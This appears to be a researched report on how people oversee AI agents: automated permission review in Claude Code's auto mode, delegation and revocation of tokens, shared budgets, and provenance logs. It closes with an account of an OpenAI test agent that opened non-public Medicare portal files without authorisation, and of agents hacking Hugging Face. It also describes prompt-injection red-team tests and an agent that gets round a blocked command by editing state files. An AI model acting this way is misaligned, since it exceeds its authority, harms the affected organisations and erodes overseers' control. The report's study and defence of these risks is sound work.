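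Auto mode suspends very broad "allow" rules, such as one allowing any Python program to run, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from it so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. Anthropic also hides tool results, since hostile instructions usually arrive in them. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious. The drawback is that the second model lacks context. If the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the second model can't tell whether the agent looked up that job number or made it up.

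For some actions, the user's consent makes no difference. For example, Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

For most other risky actions, the reviewer has to decide whether the user agreed to them. Under its strict instructions, a request to clean up a project's branches doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. Even so, the reviewer most often goes wrong when judging consent. The 17% miss rate from Anthropic's earlier benchmark comes from only 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For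 instance, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a pull request without giving it permission to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic could have missed fewer dangerous actions by using the quick check alone, which missed only 6.6% of them but also flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second check cut false alarms to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through.

### Attacks, flagged sessions and vague requests

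The safety company Apollo Research has since spent two weeks testing auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen the reviewer, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, but the improvement seems real. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. The attacks were much more malicious than anything Claude would normally do unprompted, and Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in everyday use.

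A second test is weaker evidence for automated review than it looks. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 hidden-instruction attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks at all, so there were very few successful attacks for the review to prevent. The effect is clearer in Codex, which has its own automated review. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with the review turned on. OpenAI released a new version of the review shortly afterwards.

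Anthropic's comparison of serious harm in real sessions (6.3% with manual approval, 2.4% in auto mode) is harder to interpret. Users chose their own mode, all the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and the rates apply only to sessions that safety systems had flagged. If those systems flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often and caught every session with serious harm, the overall rate of serious harm would be the same in both modes. Auto mode sessions could be flagged more often if a blocked attempt is enough to get a session flagged. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode.

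Vague requests are a harder test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, AmPermBench, from 128 requests for software operations work in which the goal was clear but the limits weren't, such as how much the agent could touch or how much risk it could take. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those it should have blocked.

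One reason is that 36.8% of the actions were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode doesn't review. When the usual command wasn't available, the agent often got the same result by editing a file that records the state of the system. Even among the 160 actions it reviewed, the reviewer missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose requests that are hard to judge, so their results don't contradict the 17%. They suggest that automated review is least reliable when the user hasn't made her limits clear. Anthropic has revised the reviewer since the April test, so the 70.3% may be out of date. The gap for project files remained in version 2.1.288, which *Shall We Approve?* (2026) used as a baseline in October. Anthropic exempts edits to these files from automated review because developers can review them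 through version control, which keeps earlier versions. That is a fair reason for ordinary code, but a later review can't undo the effect of an edit that has already changed a running system.

### What products use, and two other options

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compared 59 research papers with 21 products as of April 2026 and sorted the ways of involving people into five categories.

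| Method | What the person does | Papers | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | Sets which files, tools and networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
| Approval during the work | Allows or denies an action or a plan | 5 | 15 |
| Written policy | Writes rules for the agent | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labels | Marks which data or tools to trust | 8 | 0 |
| Checks against the request | Nothing extra, since the system compares actions with the original request | 5 | 0 |

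From this they concluded that no product relies on a model alone to judge whether an action is safe, which is no longer true. Auto mode compares the agent's actions with the user's messages and can let an action run without a person reviewing it. It was already in use when Ji and colleagues submitted their evaluation on 4 April, so the claim may have been out of date from the start. The finding that most products ask for approval has held up better. Four of the five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried asked the user for approval at least some of the time.

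Wang and colleagues also treat the products' shared reliance on people as evidence that human judgement works better. But companies may have chosen approval prompts because they are easy to build, and Claude Code, one of the 21 products, has since changed its default. Their stronger argument is that a request can leave out something only the user knows, as Ana's leaves out whether she wants insurance, and a better model can't supply it.

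Approving a plan can bring out some of that missing information. In ACE, a research system in the survey, the user approves one abstract plan instead of each step. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan, then asks again when it submits the finished code. Under a similar arrangement, Ana might first approve the kind of journey and then the ticket itself.

Most of these arrangements assume that someone is available to answer, but Ana might be in a meeting or asleep. Wang and colleagues describe approval as a pause in the agent's work and classify it by six features, which don't include how long the agent can wait.

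Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, allows for a delay. The assistant's software sends a request to the service that handles Ana's login, which notifies her on her phone. She approves or refuses there, and the service issues a token only if she approves. If she doesn't answer in time, the request expires. Security engineers call this out-of-band approval, because the request reaches her through a separate channel. The assistant can do other work while it waits, and it can't approve the request itself as long as it has no access to her phone. But the cheap fare may be gone by the time she looks, and a vague message is as hard to judge on her phone as on a laptop.

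For actions that the user can undo, Yan proposes a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. The countdown treats Ana's silence as approval, whereas CIBA treats it as refusal. Treating silence as approval is tolerable for a seat she can release later but a bad rule for a non-refundable ticket.

### What the person still decides

A user of auto mode still decides what to ask for, and her wording matters more than it did before, because the reviewer treats her messages as the evidence of what she allowed. It may take a loose phrase as permission to delete something, when a colleague would probably have understood what she meant.

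She can also tell the reviewer which places to trust. By default it trusts only the code repository the agent is working in, and a company can add its own servers and storage. Anthropic expects most organisations to need no other setting. Anthropic wrote the rest, including the instructions for recognising consent and more than 20 default rules on what to block. So for most users, the company that sells the agent makes a large part of each decision.

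Automated review still depends on standing rules for an employer's firmest limits. If the employer adds an ordinary blocking rule to the reviewer's instructions, a developer can override it with an exception of her own. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule in centrally managed settings. This rule takes effect before the reviewer sees the action, and the developer can't override it.

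The user also learns less about what the agent tried to do. The model in Yan's experiment passed doubtful actions to the person, who approved 46% of the overreach. Auto mode returns them to the agent, which may find another way without telling the user. This probably prevents more harm, since it doesn't depend on the user refusing. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control, which auto mode blocked. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block. But if the reviewer wrongly allows an action, the user gets no prompt.

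She also has to decide when not to use automated review. Anthropic concedes that automated review is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The company advises users to check high-stakes changes themselves, but to do that she has to recognise a high-stakes task before the agent starts, when she knows least about what it will do.

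## What happens when an agent passes its authority on, and how is it taken back?

So far, Ana's assistant has done the whole job alone. But it could start a second agent to search for return trains while it works on the outward journey, or hire another company's agent that specialises in rail fares. *CAPMAS* (2026) describes systems of several agents as the standard design for complex AI applications. The second agent may also be able to pass work to a third, which South calls recursive delegation. Ana dealt only with the first agent, so her limits have to apply to every later agent, and she has to be able to withdraw their authority too.

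### Narrowing authority at each step

Each agent should pass on only the authority that the next one needs. Security engineers call this narrowing attenuation, and it means that no recipient holds more authority than the giver. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that only has to summarise information and so shouldn't inherit permission to change it. Agents often pass on authority without explicitly narrowing it. They can also lose information in the handover, so that a helper calls a service with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user.

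*AgentCap* (2026) describes a way to enforce attenuation:

1. The assistant creates a child token with narrower limits and signs it. The system treats a token with wider limits as malformed.
2. A rule must allow this type of agent to delegate to that type. The rule also caps the length of the chain.
3. When the helper uses its token, a verifier works back from that token towards the original grant. At each link it checks the signature, whether the limits are no wider than the giver's, and whether anyone has revoked the link.
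4. The verifier then checks the signature on the original grant. If any link fails, the whole chain fails.

The third step requires software to tell which of two permissions is narrower, which is easy for $250 and $400. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that attenuation needs an ordering for scopes too, and that this ordering depends on the field. For instance, neither of the two calendar scopes compared earlier is narrower than the other, so an assistant that can read only Ana's work calendar can't pass on access to the busy hours in all her calendars.

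### How $400 becomes $800

Suppose Ana wants to spend at most $400 on a round trip. Her assistant asks one helper to buy the outbound ticket and another to buy the return ticket, and gives each a token with a $400 limit. Neither helper has more authority than the assistant, so every attenuation check passes. Each helper then buys a $400 ticket, so Ana spends $800.

Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that narrowing a scope doesn't use anything up. Two helpers can both have permission to search for trains, but they can't both spend the same dollar. The limit in each token caps spending only under that token and doesn't account for what the other helper has spent, so the two can overspend together. Zhu and Wang also cite a catalogue of 63 budget overruns in production systems.

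The simplest fix is to let the helpers search and leave all payments to the assistant. If the helpers need to buy tickets themselves, the assistant could give each a $200 limit, for a total of $400. But one helper might then have too little while the other has money left over. If the outward ticket costs $250 and the return $120, the first helper can't buy its ticket even though the total is only $370.

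A shared balance avoids this. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a protocol that reserves money before each purchase. For Ana's journey, it could work like this:

| Event | Result | Still available |
|---|---|---|
| Ana sets the budget | | $400 |
| The outward helper requests $250 | Reserved | $150 |
| The return helper requests $180 at the same moment | Refused | $150 |
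| The return helper finds a $120 ticket and tries again | Reserved | $30 |

The ledger that holds the balance handles competing requests one at a time, so two helpers can't both reserve the same $400. After a successful reservation, the system issues a single-use credential for that exact purchase, which expires within seconds or minutes. The payment system checks the credential and marks it as used.

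*Provable Authority* gives the example of a company's purchasing agent that has $5,000 left in its monthly budget when two $4,000 requests arrive together. The paper's ledger reserves money for one and rejects the other. The company doesn't let this agent delegate further, but the same ledger could protect a budget that several agents share. The paper comes from ChainIT, which has its own payment platform, and it describes a design without reporting any tests.

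The ledger also has to cover every payment. If one helper buys a train ticket and another books a coach elsewhere, neither seller can add up the total. Ana would need a ledger somewhere both payments pass through, such as her payment provider.

Lost messages cause a further problem. Suppose the outward helper reserves $250 and sends the payment, but the confirmation never arrives. After a minute, its software marks the payment as failed and returns the $250 to the balance. The return helper buys a $380 ticket, and then the first payment goes through, bringing Ana's total spending to $630.

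Zhu and Wang show that a longer wait can't solve this, because the software can't distinguish a payment that never happened from one whose confirmation is late. In their protocol, the money stays reserved until the receiving service proves either that it made the charge or that it didn't and no longer can. If the service never answers, Ana can't use that $250 for anything else. A helper that loses contact with the ledger must also stop spending, unless it already has a share set aside. The protocol stayed within budget in model checks and simulated crashes, but the researchers didn't test it with live agents or real payments.

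### Which agents count in an access decision

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) defines a standard way to pass authority along. Ana's assistant sends its own token, and one that identifies the helper, to an authorisation server. If its policy allows the handover, the server issues a new token, which may have a narrower scope. Like the delegation tokens described earlier, the new token has Ana as its subject and the helper as its actor. With each further exchange, the server can place the previous actors inside the new actor field.

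If the assistant hires a rail-fare agent, which then hires a ticket-buying agent, the final token could contain:

| Position in the token | Party | Can the booking site consider it when deciding on access? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ana | Yes |
| Current actor | Ticket-buying agent | Yes |
| Previous actor | Rail-fare agent | No |
| First actor | Ana's assistant | No |

For the last two rows, the standard specifies that earlier actors are "informational only" and that a service must not consider them in access decisions. Suppose the booking site distrusts the rail-fare agent because that agent has sent fraudulent orders before. The site can see the agent in the token but, under the standard, can't refuse the purchase for that reason. The authorisation server could have refused the exchange if it had a record of the earlier fraud. The list of earlier actors is still useful for reconstructing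 events after something goes wrong.

A complete history of delegation also doesn't show that the authority narrowed along the way. *Bounded Agents* stresses that recording a chain doesn't attenuate it, and that token exchange doesn't compute a smaller scope at each step. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating the chain over several exchanges. The draft proposes six sets of rules, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose.

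### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

Token exchange requires a call to the authorisation server at every handover. This slows the agents down, but the server can refuse a handover and has a record of the tokens it has issued. Macaroons and Biscuits are token formats that let the holder create a narrower token without contacting the issuer.

With a macaroon, the assistant adds a restriction such as "only trains on Thursday" and computes a new signature from the old signature and the restriction. It passes on only the new signature. The helper can add more restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove one without the earlier signature. Biscuits achieve a similar result with public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without holding the issuer's secret key.

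This protects the limits only after someone has chosen them. As with Progent, a model may draft them from the user's request, and the cryptography can't correct a mistake in that draft. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that it only stops later agents from widening the limits.

These formats don't protect a shared budget either, since the assistant can give two helpers the same $400 macaroon. The issuer isn't involved in the handover, so it may have no record of the helpers' tokens, which makes them harder to revoke.

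### Several companies, or several users

Both approaches are harder to use when a chain crosses between organisations. South describes a financial adviser's agent that collects a user's data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single login provider covers all three, so the agent has to prove to the investment platform that the user's authority, which it received through the bank, is genuine.

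Under one draft standard, the agent presents the token issued by the first organisation to the second, which exchanges it for a token of its own and carries over the identities of the user and the agent. The second organisation still has to trust the first. The two may also describe permissions differently, which makes it hard to check that the new token grants no more than the old one. McGuinness (2026) reports in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token.

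A shared agent, such as the department assistant mentioned earlier, raises a different problem. In another of South's examples, a chief financial officer has an agent answer questions in a group chat. The agent can look up salaries because she can, so it may reveal them to colleagues who aren't allowed to see them. Every lookup is within her permissions, so the breach happens only when the agent posts the answer.

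One solution is to limit the agent to information that everyone in the chat may see, but South found no standard method for working out what that is. The limit could also be inconvenient, because if an intern joined the chat, the agent would lose access to everything the intern can't see, even when the finance chief asked the question. She might reasonably prefer a private reply, but then the agent has to track who will read each answer as well as who asked.

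### Taking authority back

Suppose Ana notices that her assistant is looking for trains to the wrong city, and she revokes its access. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting the token until it expires. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates the possible damage by multiplying the agent's speed by the time left:

calls after revocation = calls per minute × minutes left on the token

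An agent that makes 10 calls a minute can make 600 more after Ana revokes its access if its token has an hour left, but only 50 if it has five minutes left. Short-lived tokens therefore limit the damage, provided that the server does not renew them after she revokes access. They also mean more work for the server, which must issue 96 five-minute tokens for an eight-hour job.

Parakhin also simulated an agent that made 100 calls a second, and compared four ways to end its access:

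| Method | Limit on calls after revocation | Calls in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a 60-second token to expire | Speed × token lifetime | 6,000 |
| Check the token's status when the agent uses it | Speed × (network delay + checking delay) | 2,400 |
| Notify token holders immediately | Speed × network delay | 500 |
| Limit each token to 50 calls | 50, at any speed | 50 |

The simulation mostly repeats the formulas, so it is little evidence of how the methods would perform in a real system. But the last row shows that counting calls has a real advantage, because a faster agent can't do more with the token. The right call limit depends on the action. Fifty more train searches would hardly matter to Ana, but fifty more purchases would, so a token for payments should work only once.

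Ana also needs her revocation to reach the helpers. Under the token exchange standard, a new token is not tightly linked to the old one, and whether a revocation is passed on depends on the implementation. If Ana revokes her assistant's token, the rail-fare agent's token may still work. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests that each token refer to its parent, so that a service can check the whole chain and reject it if any token in it is no longer valid. *AgentCap* also checks every link. The service then needs current information about revocations, from an extra network request or a recent list, and loses some of the speed of offline tokens.

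Services can also report security events, including revocations, to one another in close to real time, using messages defined by the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework. Another of the foundation's protocols, OpenID Provider Commands, lets a login provider send a service a direct command to end a user's session. Both help only where services have adopted them. In 2025, South still considered the problem of revoking access down a chain of offline tokens largely unsolved.

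Revoking a token also leaves the agent registered, so it may be able to get another. South recommends that a company delete an agent's identity everywhere (de-provisioning) when it retires the agent or suspects that someone has compromised it. Many companies already remove departing employees' accounts through the SCIM standard, and an experimental extension would cover agents. The company would send a delete command to its central identity system, which would signal connected services to remove the agent from their access lists. The company would also have to shut down or reassign anything the agent owned, such as a scheduled job. For a consumer like Ana, the process would start when she deletes the assistant or withdraws its permissions.

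### What revocation leaves behind

Even immediate revocation can come too late to stop an action already under way. Suppose the booking site accepts an order at 2:59 and puts it in a queue, Ana revokes the assistant's access at 3:00, and the site charges her card at 3:01. The site may have checked the token only when it accepted the order, not before the charge. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists other things that can outlast a revoked token, including credentials that the agent obtained with it and the results of permission checks that a service has stored.

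A "cancel" button has the same weakness. MCP treats cancellation as a request, and so does A2A, a protocol that agents use to pass tasks to each other. A reply confirming the cancellation doesn't prove that all the work has stopped.

In this second paper, Zhu and Wang propose that each service set up a barrier at the point where an action takes effect, such as just before the service charges a card. Once the barrier is in place, the service refuses any new action under the old authority and accounts for everything it had already accepted. If a service can't provide that account, the system reports the result as indeterminate instead of assuming the work has stopped. In a small set of simulated tests, cancellation alone let a scheduled action through, while revocation with a barrier blocked it.

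If the rail-fare agent also works for Ben, the barrier has to let it continue with Ben's booking after Ana's revocation. It also has to stop the agent from finishing Ana's booking under Ben's authority.

Revocation doesn't reverse a finished action. If the assistant has already bought a non-refundable ticket, Ana depends on the seller's goodwill to get her money back. Revocation also doesn't remove copies. A helper that saved her appointments to its own storage still has them after its token stops working, and anyone who copied her password can use it until she changes it. To get the appointments deleted, Ana would first have to find out which helpers her assistant hired.

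## Can an action be traced to the person who authorised it?

Ana needs action provenance to find out which helpers have her appointments. Action provenance is a record of which agent did what, under whose authority, and through what steps. She could also use it to trace a charge on her card back through the ticket-buying agent and the rail-fare agent to her own request. How far back she can trace it depends on what each company recorded and whether it will show her.

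### Labels on files

The word "provenance" more often refers to content. Some AI companies watermark images or text with patterns that software can detect and people usually can't. Content can also carry a signed label. Under C2PA, an industry standard, the program that makes a picture can attach a signed statement of how it did so, with a hash of the picture. If someone later alters the picture, the hash no longer matches.

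Either method can show that a particular model produced a file, but not who authorised an action. Suppose Ana's boss receives her resignation by email, and a watermark shows that her AI assistant wrote it. Ana may have asked for a draft and never meant to send it. If the assistant had instead sent an old letter that Ana wrote herself, there would be no watermark. When the assistant buys a ticket, it sends the booking site a request, which contains no picture or text to watermark.

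Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, therefore propose a broader kind of mark, an agent identifier, which can be attached to anything an agent outputs. It might be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to a service. They also warn that people can easily remove watermarks. An identifier can show Ana which agent acted, but to find out whether the agent was allowed to act, she also needs a record of the permissions she granted it.

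### What a useful record contains

Suppose the assistant buys a $360 ticket for the 2:05 p.m. train. The booking site could record the purchase in either of these ways, depending on how the assistant signed in.

| Field | With Ana's password | With delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Ana's account | Ana's account |
| Agent instance | None | Ana's assistant, session 5812 |
| Model version | None | The model and version behind the assistant |
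| Grant | Ana's login session | Ana's grant: train tickets, up to $400, until 6 p.m. |
| Action | Buy a ticket | Buy a ticket |
| Inputs | Thursday, 2:05 p.m., one seat, saved card | The same |
| Result | $360 charged, ticket issued | The same |
| Time | Tuesday, 10:14:09 UTC | The same |
| Parent step | None | Fare search at 10:13:40, following Ana's request at 10:12:55 |

The password log is exactly the one that Ana would have produced by buying the ticket herself.

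Few sites will have everything in the delegation log. An ordinary OAuth token doesn't carry the model version or the parent step, so the assistant would have to send them separately. The version is useful because companies update their models. Someone investigating a bad purchase from March needs to test the model that made it, which may no longer be the one in use.

If every helper's record has a parent step field, which points to the step that started the helper, Ana can follow the chain of agents back one link at a time. Without that field, she may not even learn that there was a helper. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created another one.

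Even the fuller log doesn't show that Ana authorised this train. She authorised train tickets up to $400, and the assistant chose the 2:05.

### Detecting changes to a log

The company behind the assistant holds much of the record, and it may be tempted to edit it once Ana complains. A hash-linked log makes such edits visible. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so that

hash of entry *n* = H(contents of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

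where H is the function that computes the hash. Suppose entry 41 shows that the assistant saw a better train for $250, and an employee deletes that line. The hash of entry 41 changes, and it no longer matches the copy in entry 42.

The employee could use a computer to recompute entry 42 and every later entry in a moment, but an auditor could still detect the change if an outsider already had a copy of one of the later hashes. The company might send its latest hash to an independent service every night. An auditor could then recompute the chain and check whether it still leads to the same hash. The service would receive only a short code that doesn't reveal where Ana travels. Websites' security certificates already go into public logs that work on a similar principle.

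The company can still cheat by rewriting anything it has added to the log since the last nightly hash. It could also show the auditor and Ana different versions of the log, and they would only find out by comparing hashes.

A simpler protection is to have somebody else hold the log. The delegation token that South and colleagues propose can include a log's address, so Ana could choose a logging service she trusts. The booking site also keeps its own record of the purchase, which the assistant's company can't edit. According to Chan and colleagues, the assistant's company can see from its log how a tool affected the agent's behaviour as a whole, while the tool's provider, here the booking site, may have more information in its log about the impacts of the tool itself.

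### What an intact log leaves out

Hashes protect an entry only after it is recorded, and a false entry gets a valid hash just as a true one does. If the assistant's software never recorded the $250 train booking, the chain would still be unbroken.

The best check on a log is probably a second record kept by a party with different interests. If the booking site logged 14 searches and the assistant's company logged 13, at least one log is wrong. A checkpoint can also log each call before forwarding it, so that no call passes through unrecorded, but it won't record calls from an agent that finds a way around it.

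Missing entries also make failures harder to reconstruct. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues tested detected far fewer violations when its record had gaps.

A log of calls also doesn't record why the assistant chose a train. If Ana asks, the assistant will give a reason, perhaps that only the 5 a.m. train would get her to an 11 a.m. meeting. Chan and colleagues suggest that logs could include an agent's internal reasoning, the text it writes to itself as it works. That text is better evidence than an explanation written after a complaint, since it at least was written at the time of the decision. But the model produces both, and Passi and Singh's warning that such accounts are often incomplete or wrong applies to both.

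The logged calls allow a partial check of the assistant's explanation. If the assistant never opened Ana's calendar before it bought the ticket, and she hadn't mentioned the meeting, the meeting can't have been the reason. If it did open the calendar, its explanation is plausible, but the log can't confirm it.

### The 2024 proposal for visibility

*Visibility into AI Agents* was an early attempt to work out who should keep such records and who should see them. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to improve it. The deployer, the company that runs the agent and serves it to users, would do most of the work because all the agent's inputs and outputs already pass through its systems, whereas a booking site, for example, has access only to the requests it receives.

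An identifier could link to an "agent card". The card could include past incidents, like the instance IDs described earlier, and also list the instance's tools and permissions and name its user, developers and deployer. A regulator that found the identifier in a scam agent's transactions would then know which deployer to contact.

Real-time monitoring can check actions as they happen without storing them, just as a messaging app can delete an abusive message without keeping a copy of the chat. The monitor has to decide immediately, so it works best for clear rules such as a spending cap.

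Logs are better for problems that nobody recognises at the time. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens CVs, interviews candidates and decides whom to hire. Any bias might become apparent only after years, or only when someone compares many companies that use such agents. A log may therefore have to outlast the agent. If a user replaces the agent with another that has the same memory and goals, an investigator may need to join the two logs.

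The paper presents these measures as options that need more research, and doesn't call for companies to adopt them at once. The main difficulty is that the measures rely heavily on deployers. People can run a downloadable model on their own computers, or build an agent from several companies' systems so that none of the companies sees the whole agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could notice the largest of these deployments by the computing power they use, but that wouldn't help with one person's agent on a laptop.

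### Records held by several organisations

A trace often has to cross from one organisation to another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, sorts such situations into three tiers by how much governance the agents have in common. The table's last column applies the tiers to Ana's records.

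| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | A booking site makes its own search, payment and refund agents keep the same kind of log |
| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment | Rail and coach companies in one marketplace agree to keep records for a year and produce them in a dispute |
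| Open environments | No central authority | The assistant deals with any site on the web, and no common rules cover what the sites record |

The framework's main point is that the available controls, and the people who can use them, change from tier to tier, with control moving further beyond the reach of the organisation that deployed the agent. Tracing fits this pattern well. A company can read its own agents' logs at any time, but a trace across the open web can end at the first company that kept no records or won't answer.

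Reid and colleagues also list failures that could keep an investigator from learning what agents had arranged, even with a complete log. The agents might coordinate through messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, or their communication might gradually change until people can't follow it.

The framework analyses only failures that arise between two or more agents, and it leaves out cases where the people in charge break the rules they agreed to. It therefore doesn't cover a company that finds something bad in its log and says nothing. When the framework came out on 10 August 2026, an OpenAI agent had already got into an Australian government portal, and the government didn't know.

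### The Medicare breach

Researchers get statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, from a separate portal. In June 2026, an agent in an internal OpenAI test opened non-public files on that portal without authorisation while looking for information on public spending on medicine. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI's statement that the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review found no evidence of access to patient records.

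Government emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November show that the news spread slowly. These dates come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date | Event | Time since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent opens the files | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | Up to 54 days |
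| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | Almost 83 days |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email | 84 days |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 days |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | About 92 days |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 days |

Many accounts date the access to 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States. A log without a time zone could easily confuse an investigator in the same way.

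The case was a partial success as a test of tracing. Weeks after the event, OpenAI could still use its records to connect the access to an agent, its task and the information it had reached. But nobody had noticed the incident until OpenAI retrospectively reviewed billions of evaluation and training runs. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), that review followed revelations that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a US technology company.

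Government systems missed the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Tracing the breach therefore depended on OpenAI reporting it, even though the result would embarrass the company. If the agent had signed its requests, Services Australia would have known whom to call, but only after noticing that something was wrong.

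Accountability also includes explaining what happened, and OpenAI was slow to do so. It had documented the incident at least 29 days before it told the agency. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI should have informed the affected parties much sooner, even with partial information. He also said that staff had treated the breach as a technical problem and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"*, a Polish report based on the BBC's.

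The email went to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The news only reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. The government was responsible for these delays, though they were short compared with OpenAI's.

The trail doesn't lead to anyone who authorised the access, and perhaps nobody did. OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend". When an agent oversteps like this, even a perfect record can show only who launched it and what task they gave it. Whether that person or the company is liable is a separate question.

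OpenAI is still looking for other cases. Information Age reports that the company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and is using AI models, running on about 7,000 dedicated GPUs, to search around 50 petabytes of data. The search costs more than $500,000 a day. A person would need 66 million years to read all the data, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*, so OpenAI depends on its models to detect misbehaviour by other models.

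OpenAI now monitors its tests in real time, with an alarm for forbidden uses of the internet. According to TVN24, Kwon says these changes let OpenAI notify the state of New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours. But The News International dates that breach to June as well, so the 48 hours probably began when OpenAI discovered it. The notification was much faster than in the Medicare case, but it isn't evidence that the alarm detects breaches as they happen.

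### Duties to report and to keep records

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report such incidents. They conceded that they currently decide for themselves whether to report them, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report based on Reuters. In November, the government said it would make reporting mandatory and planned to put a law before parliament in 2027.

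Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a new regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that don't "rapidly" notify the government. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered, but hadn't released the full review when the article was published. Albanese suggested that this was for national security reasons.

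A duty to report wouldn't have helped before August, because OpenAI hadn't yet found the incident. It also does little good if a company has kept no records to search. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

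These duties haven't started yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that already come under EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

The Act probably wouldn't help Ana much, because booking trains isn't on the list of high-risk uses. It also doesn't generally require a log to name whoever authorised an action. Its closest requirement is for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, where the log must identify the people who verified a match.

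### The user's privacy

An assistant that books Ana's trains, reads her calendar and answers her email leaves a record of where she goes, whom she meets and when she is ill. Chan and colleagues accept that information about agents may amount to information about their users if agents take over enough of people's activities. Agents may be easier to watch than people because so much of what they do passes through a few deployers, and a government or deployer could abuse that access.

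Businesses have similar worries about their own secrets, and some providers sell access to models with "no logging", which can still mean storing logs for a short time. Google's version kept them for 72 hours at the time of the 2024 paper.

One reply is to limit who can see the records and in how much detail. A researcher who wants to know how many tickets agents buy needs only totals. A regulator that suspects a seller of fraud could start with records with the buyers' names removed. It could then get Ana's name by showing a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator. Chan and colleagues also suggest collecting more information about riskier activities, citing the US commodity trading regulator, which collects identifying details of traders above a certain volume. They also suggest a data trust, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the records.

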